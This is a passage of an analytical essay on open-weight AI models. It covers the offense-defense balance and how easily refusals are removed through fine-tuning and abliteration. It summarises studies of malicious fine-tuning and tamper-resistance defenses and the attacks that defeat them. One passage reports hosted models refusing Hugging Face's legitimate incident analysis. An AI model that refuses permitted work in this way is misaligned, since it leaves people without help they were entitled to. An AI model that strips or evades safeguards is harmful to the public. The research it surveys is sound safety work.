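Large technology companies best support the claim that compute favors defenders. Facebook has many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse of its platform. Its defenders can often see a new kind of attack coming because they know the science as well as anyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses Facebook as its example of a defender that would probably make the relevant discoveries by itself.

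But some large actors are themselves malicious. Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power and commit injustices. A government that attacks dissidents has far more compute than they do, so by Zuckerberg's reasoning the government would win.

Zuckerberg recognizes the danger of government tyranny. He wants individuals to have powerful AI agents with a private mode that even Meta can't see into. But he also wants the authorities to have a lasting advantage over people who misuse AI, and a government can use the same advantage against people it merely dislikes. Courts and elections may prevent this where they work well, but compute can't replace them where they don't.

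A well-meaning defender can have more compute than an attacker and still be outmatched on a single target. Suppose a national security agency has 100 times as much compute as a gang but has to protect 1,000 systems. If the agency divides its compute evenly and the gang concentrates on one system, the gang has ten times as much compute there. Miotti similarly argues that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to get lucky every time.

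The agency can do much better if the systems share software, because it can then find a flaw once and repair it in all 1,000 places. The value of a compute advantage depends on whether defenders can reuse their work, which varies greatly between kinds of attack.

### Why software may favor defenders

Researchers call this the offense-defense balance, which means how easy it is to attack compared with defending against the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe borrowed the idea from the study of war to ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. (Theirs is the test that Seger and colleagues later applied to open-weight models.)

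Publishing flaws helps defenders in software, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and easy to repair. Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders much less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system with one that had no master key. Scientists still have no vaccine against some viruses, so publishing how to make those viruses does less to protect people. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

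Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble these harder cases because AI can imitate people. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, which is too useful to give up and which nobody can change quickly.

A program that recognizes synthetic voices might help, but the company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news, removing the articles its developers' detector caught left ones that were harder for it to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of the new examples.

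They also found that the people who gain most from publication are those skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a model's weights extends the zone to people who couldn't afford to train the model. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because publication strengthens the same "less sophisticated actors" that he expects governments and companies to keep in check.

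Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might outweigh the harm. They were writing in 2020, mostly about research papers and models that produced text or speech. By their reasoning, a model that finds software flaws is a different case, because defenders can use it to produce the quick, complete repairs that make software easier to protect.

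Zuckerberg's main evidence also comes from software. In the Meta essay, he writes that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure, and that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities after its 2026 security incident. Wroe answers that the danger of open-weight models is deliberate misuse, and that finding bugs in the model doesn't prevent it.

They are partly talking about different things. One claim is that an open-weight model becomes safer when millions of people work on it, and Wroe is right that this doesn't stop someone from removing its safeguards. The other is that open-weight models help people repair ordinary software, such as browsers and hospital databases. The "good guy" argument depends on this second claim, which Wroe's reply doesn't address.

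### When both sides search harder

AI lets attackers and defenders put much more effort into finding software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe took their definition of the offense-defense balance from "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?", a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe. A made-up example shows that the balance need not move steadily in one direction as both sides increase their effort.

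Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side finds the same share. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they found that defenders missed. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have repaired one of those, which leaves nine that attackers can use. The last column shows what happens to people who never install the repairs.

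| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use on updated systems | Flaws attackers can use on systems that never update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 50 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 90 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 99 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first. Extra effort on both sides makes updated systems safer only once defenders have found most of the flaws. Zuckerberg's long-term hope, that superintelligence will make most of the world's code verifiably secure, corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Wroe fears a period of "cyber and other security carnage" before any stable balance, which is closer to the second row. They could both be right, since Wroe is describing an earlier period.

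Real programs differ from this one in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Programmers keep adding code, and new code brings new flaws, so defenders may never get to the bottom row. But an attacker and a defender using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer that only the attacker has found. Defenders who search a program before its release can fix those flaws before an attacker sees it. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, as Zuckerberg proposes.

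### Who gets protected, and when

The last column of the table shows the main problem with the claim that protection reaches the people under attack. A hospital that doesn't update its software gets less safe with every flaw attackers discover, however good the available fixes are. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, warns that AI-powered attacks are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and little money. The government and technology companies that Zuckerberg expects to keep order may be far from those countries.

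Some protection takes no effort from users, as when a mail provider improves its filter for all its customers at once or a website's operator repairs the site. Wide access to AI models can also help defenders whom large companies overlook. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI was important for protecting voting and benefits systems, though he was otherwise scathing about Zuckerberg and thought only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models. Open weights make protection available to a poor country or a small charity, but somebody there still has to run the model, understand the results and make the repairs.

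Protection also has to arrive in time. Hosted models' six-month lead could give defenders time to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. Alexander makes this point about AI systems that try to seize power, and it applies to hacking too. Six months may be long enough to repair a popular web browser, but it is unlikely to be long enough to replace the old equipment in every hospital.

Against human misuse, Alexander relies more on politics than on good AI. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, and governments to then panic and ban the models. He would be shocked if defenders prevented this, but he thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that defenders should get the chance to try. He expects early disasters to be survivable but alarming enough to make people act.

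A ban would come too late for models already in circulation, though it could prevent the release of more capable ones. Alexander also acknowledges that his expectation might be wrong for bioterrorism, because attempts are so rare that AI might improve enormously between one and the next, leaving no small disaster before a large one. Miotti objects that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to reach people.

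Wroe is more hopeful than his gun comparison suggests. He thinks defenders can keep pace with attackers if developers deploy new models cautiously. He and Zuckerberg both want defenders to have time to prepare, but Zuckerberg would give them that time without making the public wait much longer for new models.

### How much better defense has to be

Even if defenders have an advantage, it may not be large enough. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year and 1 percent succeed, so 10 get through. AI then makes attacks so cheap that criminals make ten times as many, but it also helps defenders cut the success rate in half. Of the 10,000 attacks a year, 50 now get through.

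| | Attacks | Success rate | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 percent | 10 |
| With AI on both sides | 10,000 | 0.5 percent | 50 |
| Defense keeps pace | 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 |

Defense keeps pace only if the success rate of attacks falls by the same factor as their number grows. If there are ten times as many attacks, the success rate has to fall by a factor of ten. If it only halves, a security company could truthfully say that each attack is half as likely to succeed, even though five times as many are getting through.

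Even if AI lets a gang break into ten times as many companies, the number of completed attacks may grow by less, because the gang may not have enough people to negotiate all the ransoms and launder the money. The damage per attack can also change. If AI helps companies detect intruders sooner, 50 short break-ins may do less total damage than 10 long ones did.

For a catastrophe, the chance of even one success matters more than the average number of successes. Suppose 10 groups a year attempt something catastrophic, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 100 while better defenses halve each group's chance, the annual risk rises to about 5 percent. Most years would still pass without a catastrophe, so defenders could easily believe they were keeping up.

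## How easily safeguards are removed from downloaded models

The "good guy" argument depends on criminals having models that do what they ask, which is a safe assumption about anyone with a downloaded model. Removing a model's refusals was already cheap in 2023, and by 2026 it no longer took much skill. How much harm this enables is less clear, because a model that accepts every request may still give useless answers.

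### Why refusals come off

Refusal training changes which questions a model will answer but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls such safeguards a "thin layer above a capable model". A model with enough chemistry knowledge to help a doctoral student can also explain explosives, and little besides its refusal training keeps it from explaining them to a bomber.

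Someone who removes a model's refusals has very little to teach it. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, fine-tuned open-weight models on material from 600 Korean fraud cases. The models then gave harmful advice about a wide range of crimes. Since the material covered only fraud, much of that advice must have come from their earlier training.

### What removal costs

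The first well-known demonstration used a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed its refusals through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They needed ten harmful examples and no more than a few dollars.

Later that month, three other researchers did much the same to the largest version of Llama 2, which anyone could download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the cost of their computing at under $200. According to Hadley, the work took a single graphics card and cut the model's refusal rate to roughly 1 percent. By Harris's standard, removing the safeguards should have cost about as much as training the model, which was at least $1.7 million, or more than 8,500 times the computing cost. But the $200 doesn't include the researchers' expertise, which most criminals lacked.

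By 2026, software could supply much of that expertise. In May, the Financial Times tested a free program with Alice, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models, and the Irish Times published the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used the program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

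The program's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures. Google didn't dispute the general problem, which it called "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment. GitHub, which hosts the program, said it prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks but allows code with educational value, even if someone could use it to develop malware.

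Most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it. NPR found over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. That count includes only models altered by abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly instead of training it further. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that this once took a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. His company sells safety testing, so it benefits from public concern, but the newspaper's test supports his claim.

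*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models and found that safeguards were not consistently harder to remove from the newer ones.

Hadley says that removing safeguards gets harder as models get larger, but researchers have done it on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Very large models are also too big to run at home. Hadley considers this a logistical problem that disappears once somebody with enough hardware sells access to a model without safeguards. Businesses already sell access to uncensored models in general. The Strategist, a site run by an Australian policy institute, describes services that accept cryptocurrency, promise to keep no logs and advertise how rarely their models refuse requests.

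### What the counts leave out

A count of altered models doesn't show who uses them or for what. One model may appear on Hugging Face several times in different file formats, and many copies may be unused. The original developer receives no record of use, even when someone runs a copy every day. Security researchers and writers could account for many of the thirteen million downloads, as could people who each downloaded several models.

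Bahrad Sokhansanj collected 8,608 repositories of altered models for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). More than half of the models came in a format suited to home computers. The top 5 percent of publishers accounted for over 60 percent of downloads, so Hugging Face could make altered models less convenient for casual users by acting against those accounts. But the developer of the program in the newspaper's test told NPR he was working to keep it available if platforms removed altered models.

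The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards, and another recommended a program for removing them. Neither account shows that anyone completed a crime. The link to harm is clearer for altered image models, which people use to make sexual images of children.

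Some criminals sell access to uncensored models as a service. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of 212 cases, which identified eight language models behind services that wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated attack code. Some of those services used uncensored models. This is better evidence of criminal demand than a download count, but it doesn't show how much more criminals stole by using the models.

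Hadley's organization has recorded more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI to help with a real plot or attack. He doesn't say how many of the cases involved altered models. NPR notes that people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place, so these deaths can't simply be attributed to tampering.

### Dangerous or merely compliant?

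Hadley's organization also tested how readily models help terrorists. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the models, altered versions that other people had published, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the harmful requests.

The gap is smaller than those figures suggest because unaltered models did not reliably refuse either. Across the whole test, models fully refused 57 percent of requests. In another 15 percent of responses, they warned about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. The compliance rate rose from 17 to 42 percent when testers asked for the same information as a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. The testers made each request once and used no jailbreaks. A person willing to lie about their purpose could therefore get a good deal of help without altering a model.

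How often a model complies is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Removing refusals can make a model's other answers worse. Hadley counts an answer as useful to a terrorist only if it goes beyond what they could readily find elsewhere, so a confident but wrong answer doesn't count. By this test, around a third of all responses gave real help toward making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, but he doesn't give separate figures for the altered models.

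Demonstrations can easily blur this distinction. In April 2026, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showed members of Congress how people could exploit AI models without safeguards. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software could help people "build weapons of mass destruction". But watching a model answer a question doesn't show whether the answer would work. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), a report by a group called Crimson Flare on models stripped of their safeguards doesn't establish that a novice could build a working weapon with AI alone, because the work still takes equipment and practical skill.

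But a model doesn't need expert knowledge to do harm. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR he was more worried about altered models that cheerfully encourage a user's violent plans, especially if the user has no one else to talk to. Hadley similarly thinks small nudges can add up over a long conversation. A test of scientific or hacking ability wouldn't measure this danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

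Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its safety advisers concluded that even a version trained for harm would stay below the company's "High" threshold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the experiments behind that judgment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by counting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would alter the model.

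The researchers, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the results with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas.

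| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Did the original model refuse? | Often on one test about planning an attack, seldom on the others | Never |
| What did the extra training add? | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the refusals were gone | A slight gain in contests for professionals, within the margin of error |
| How did the result compare with o3? | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the other three | Behind or level on every test |
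| How did it compare with people? | Better than the expert baseline at written questions about biological threats, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | OpenAI had no human scores but expected a professional to solve most of the tasks |

In biology, the fine-tuned model was generally the most capable open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

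Removing refusals gave hackers no advantage, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks. In simulated computer networks, no version completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional contest problem to solve 75 percent of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system would risk being noticed long before making that many attempts.

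The study has several weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try to reteach the model the dangerous material filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the tasks an attacker would face. A better-equipped attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI also gave the other open-weight models no harmful training, so the study may have underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

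Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that gpt-oss was a tolerable release because its abilities were limited. Its refusals can't be the reason, since they vanished almost completely. A more capable model would not offer the same reassurance. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and warned that small increases could add up over a series of releases.

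### Newer models

Researchers now recommend worst-case tests for open-weight models generally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for risk assessments that cover malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues think developers should treat such tests as necessary before release. Hadley wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try removing its safeguards and publish the results. He wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major release with such a test, but OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss in 2025.

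Government testers have examined at least one much more capable model, though they did not train it for harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot already offered K3 as a hosted model and released its weights a few days after the assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

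One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the flaws with the safeguards around them switched off. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would often be harder.

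These scores are better read as a minimum than as a worst case, because training K3 specifically for hacking might raise them. Removing its refusals would probably add little, since it didn't refuse. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed every simulated network attack when given no hints. The tests were different, so the two results can't be used to measure a rate of progress, but they show why OpenAI's findings don't establish how risky later open-weight models are.

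Other recent open-weight models also have few safeguards for an attacker to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 task stages, some of which involved demonstrating or exploiting software flaws. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 refused nothing, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash refused five times and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times. Five of the seven hosted models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, even the lower-risk requests. For hacking at least, how easily safeguards can be removed may matter less than some developers' decision to release models that hardly refuse.

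### Why people want unrestricted models

Hosted models' safeguards can block defenders' work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safeguards misclassified the company's analysis of the attack as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Schwartz, who warns about stripped models, told NPR that such models are also useful for catching criminals and for cybersecurity research. Hunter suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots.

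Many other people use models with few restrictions for purposes unrelated to security. A writer at The Servitor, a personal blog, complains that mainstream models won't write violent material, which action scenes often need. Others want models for role-playing games, virtual companions or erotica. The Servitor writer distinguishes models with few restrictions from those built for hacking, and is willing to discuss only the first kind.

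Harmless and malicious users are easier to tell apart than the altered models they download. Removal tools usually strip out a model's refusals on all topics, so a novelist who wants to write a convincing murder may download the same model as someone planning a fraud. Developers could reduce demand for these models by refusing fewer requests for fiction and ordinary security work, where many of the complaints about refusals arise.

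The developer of the removal program in the Financial Times test objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. His argument has some force when the information is politically sensitive or merely offensive. It is much weaker for help with a chemical attack, because most people would gain no power from such help and any of them could be among the victims.

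## Whether open-weight models can be made to resist tampering

Removing a downloaded model's refusals takes minutes because the weights still contain the knowledge that the refusals withhold. A developer could try to make tampering harder by training the model so that fine-tuning works badly on it, or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Someone with the weights and enough time will eventually get past either safeguard, so the practical question is how long each one lasts.

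### Recovery time

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps called updates. At each update, a program gives the model a few examples, measures the error in its answers, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time as the number of updates an attacker needs before the loss on the harmful task falls to a chosen threshold. If L(t) is the loss after t updates and ε is the threshold, the recovery time is the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε.

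Attackers can choose their method, so a model's recovery time is the time the fastest available attack takes. If a model withstands 5,000 updates of one kind of fine-tuning but only 50 of another, its recovery time is 50 updates. Developers can test only the attacks they think of, so any recovery time they report is an upper limit that later research can lower.

Developers have tried three main ways to lengthen recovery time.

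| Approach | When the developer applies it | What it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Training against simulated tampering | After the model has learned | Refusals, or a block on a dangerous subject, even when someone fine-tunes the model |
| Unlearning | After the model has learned | Against use of dangerous knowledge, by suppressing or erasing it |
| Data filtering | Before the model learns | Against use of dangerous knowledge, by never teaching it |

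### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program fine-tunes a temporary version of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful that version has become. It then adjusts the original weights in a direction that would have made the attack less successful, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. Another part of the training preserves the model's ordinary abilities. In simplified form, the program tries to minimize

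a × (harmfulness after a simulated attack) + b × (loss on ordinary tasks),

where the developer chooses a and b to decide how much ordinary ability to risk for more resistance.

The defense's success depended heavily on how the researchers measured harmfulness. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few updates of an attack and then fell as usual. Training the model to make the attacked version's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

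Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks on the finished models, including many they had not used in training. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning updates, and that TAR was far more resistant than 12 other methods at a similar level of general ability. They considered only fine-tuning attacks, not jailbreaks.

Two other groups, one led by Xiangyu Qi and one by Zora Che, soon found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Both groups also found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone.

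Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the results can be misleading. One model that looked very harmful after unrestricted tampering had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on the knowledge test, so its harmful answers were probably of little use.

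Hossain and colleagues rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two attacks that need no fine-tuning: abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly, and a simple jailbreak. They tried both attacks on TAR and on SEAM, a defense that trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning also wrecks its general abilities. The jailbreak achieved little on the larger models. But on one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the share that succeeded from 2 to 73 percent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent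 for TAR.

On two other sets, abliteration succeeded against SEAM more than 90 percent of the time. TAR's results there are harder to interpret. On one set, the TAR model complied with 29 percent of requests before any attack, and the paper gives its compliance rate after abliteration as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another.

The attack is somewhat less effective than these rates suggest, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 differently altered versions of the model complied. When they picked a single version in advance, the rates on the first set were 58 percent for SEAM and 6 percent for TAR. So TAR offers some protection, but it makes the model much less capable.

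| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: harmfulness after the worst attack (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Hossain and colleagues: general knowledge score before any attack | 45 percent | 18 percent |
| Kuo and colleagues: success of abliteration, best of 96 versions | 85 percent | 26 percent |
| Kuo and colleagues: general knowledge score before any attack | 68 percent | 47 percent |

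Hossain and colleagues used weights published by TAR's inventors, while Kuo and colleagues trained their own, so the loss of ability probably isn't due to one team's mistake. The two teams used different knowledge tests, and about 8 points of the drop that Hossain and colleagues measured came from answers in the wrong format. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may be a result of this damage, since a less capable model also gives less convincing answers to harmful questions. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability, especially when they could download an undefended one.

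SEAM, by contrast, failed because it protects against an attacker who has to teach the model something harmful, and the model already knew enough to answer. Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to TAR's training. The combined defense reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from about 77 percent on an undefended model to 43 percent, and that of abliteration from 99 percent to 67 percent. A defender can keep adding attacks to the training, but an attacker needs only one that the defender left out.

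Outside testers tend to find less tamper resistance than a defense's inventors report. A review by Casper and colleagues found that inventors often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training updates, while independent testers could confirm resistance to only several hundred.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains a model on harmful and harmless examples. It scrambles the model's internal activity on the harmful ones and is meant to leave its activity on the harmless ones unchanged. This works well when nobody tampers with the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons about as well as filtering that knowledge out of the training data.

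However, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on text unrelated to biology. This suggests that the model had kept its knowledge of biology, because the new text couldn't have taught it any.

Rosati and colleagues tested unlearning on a very small language model that they had trained to sort news stories by topic. They then trained it to forget two topics, world news and business. Its accuracy on those topics fell from about 92 percent to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent scored by a model with random weights, and it remained good at the other topics. Relearning took 252 updates on average, compared with 75 for a model that had never been trained on the sorting task.

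Unlearning therefore seemed to have made the model more resistant than one that had never learned the material. But in one run, the researchers changed the model's weights without affecting its outputs, and the recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. This was a single run on a tiny model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. It still shows that recovery time can depend heavily on the attack, even when the model's answers before the attack are exactly the same.

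### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by removing material before the model is trained. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models differed mainly in what the researchers left out of the training data.

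The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive areas of biology. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of those terms, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. For the last stage, a milder version sent the flagged documents to a second program, which classified them by their content and restored nearly half. A word list alone evidently discards a lot of harmless science. Even with the second program, filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

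The researchers couldn't safely test for real weapons knowledge, so they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of these right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On subjects other than biology, the filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

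The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They found that the models substantially resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 updates, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training achieved. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore the missing knowledge.

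The attack's ten thousand updates took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. At that pace, the several hundred updates that defeat other defenses would take around half an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 updates can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good material to train on. The question set and its accompanying documents, which also covered chemistry and hacking, cost over $200,000 to create. From this, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to get than these harmless substitutes, but nobody has yet worked out how much of it an attacker would need.

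The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn, but this didn't work. The false documents often raised the filtered model's scores, perhaps because they familiarized it with the vocabulary and made the right options easier to guess.

Filtering has a more basic limit, because a model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

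O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may not add much. That is reasonable if the paper is easy to follow, but less reassuring if the attacker needs help understanding and combining many technical papers. The same limit could be useful on hosted models, where a provider could leave the dangerous material out of the model and let only vetted biologists connect it to a database that has the material.

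### Does filtering really slow an attacker?

Rosati and colleagues challenged the finding using two of O'Brien and colleagues' models. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one on 1,172 of the biology questions over 293 updates, and held out another 100 for testing. As expected, the filtered model did worse on the training questions, answering 58.5 percent correctly against the unfiltered model's 68.9 percent.

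The researchers then altered the filtered model's weights before the attack. The alteration took little compute, required no training and did not change the model's outputs, so it could not have added any knowledge of biology. After the same 293 updates, the filtered model answered 69.3 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers could also slow the unfiltered model down with an alteration.

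| Model | Questions used in training | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Filtered | 58.5 percent | 45.3 percent |
| Filtered, after the change that speeds it up | 69.3 percent | 54.0 percent |
| Unfiltered, after the change that slows it down | 61.5 percent | 42.7 percent |

Each figure is an average of three runs that differed only in the order of the questions. The standard deviation between runs reached 5 points for the filtered model's training scores, so the gap between 69.3 and 68.9 percent is too small to be meaningful. The filtered model's gain of almost 11 points is less likely to be due to chance.

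Rosati and colleagues go too far in inferring from these results that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. The altered filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one on the held-out questions, which better show whether a model has learned the subject. The alteration closed about three-fifths of the original gap. If only the fastest attack counts, the fair comparison is between the fastest attack on each model. The researchers sped up the attack on the filtered model but didn't report trying to do the same for the unfiltered one, which might have pulled ahead again.

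The two teams also ran quite different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific text and up to 10,000 updates. Rosati and colleagues used quiz questions and 293 updates, and they did not remove questions that a model can guess from the options. The filtered model scored 45.3 percent on the held-out questions, about what it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer, so the models may partly have been learning how to take the test.

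The experiment does show that slow recovery under one attack is poor evidence of resistance. A developer could use the change that slows recovery to make an ordinary model look tamper-resistant without removing anything from it. Researchers would need to repeat the longer attack on the faster version of the filtered model before relying on the 10,000-update figure.

### What a model knows and how fast it relearns

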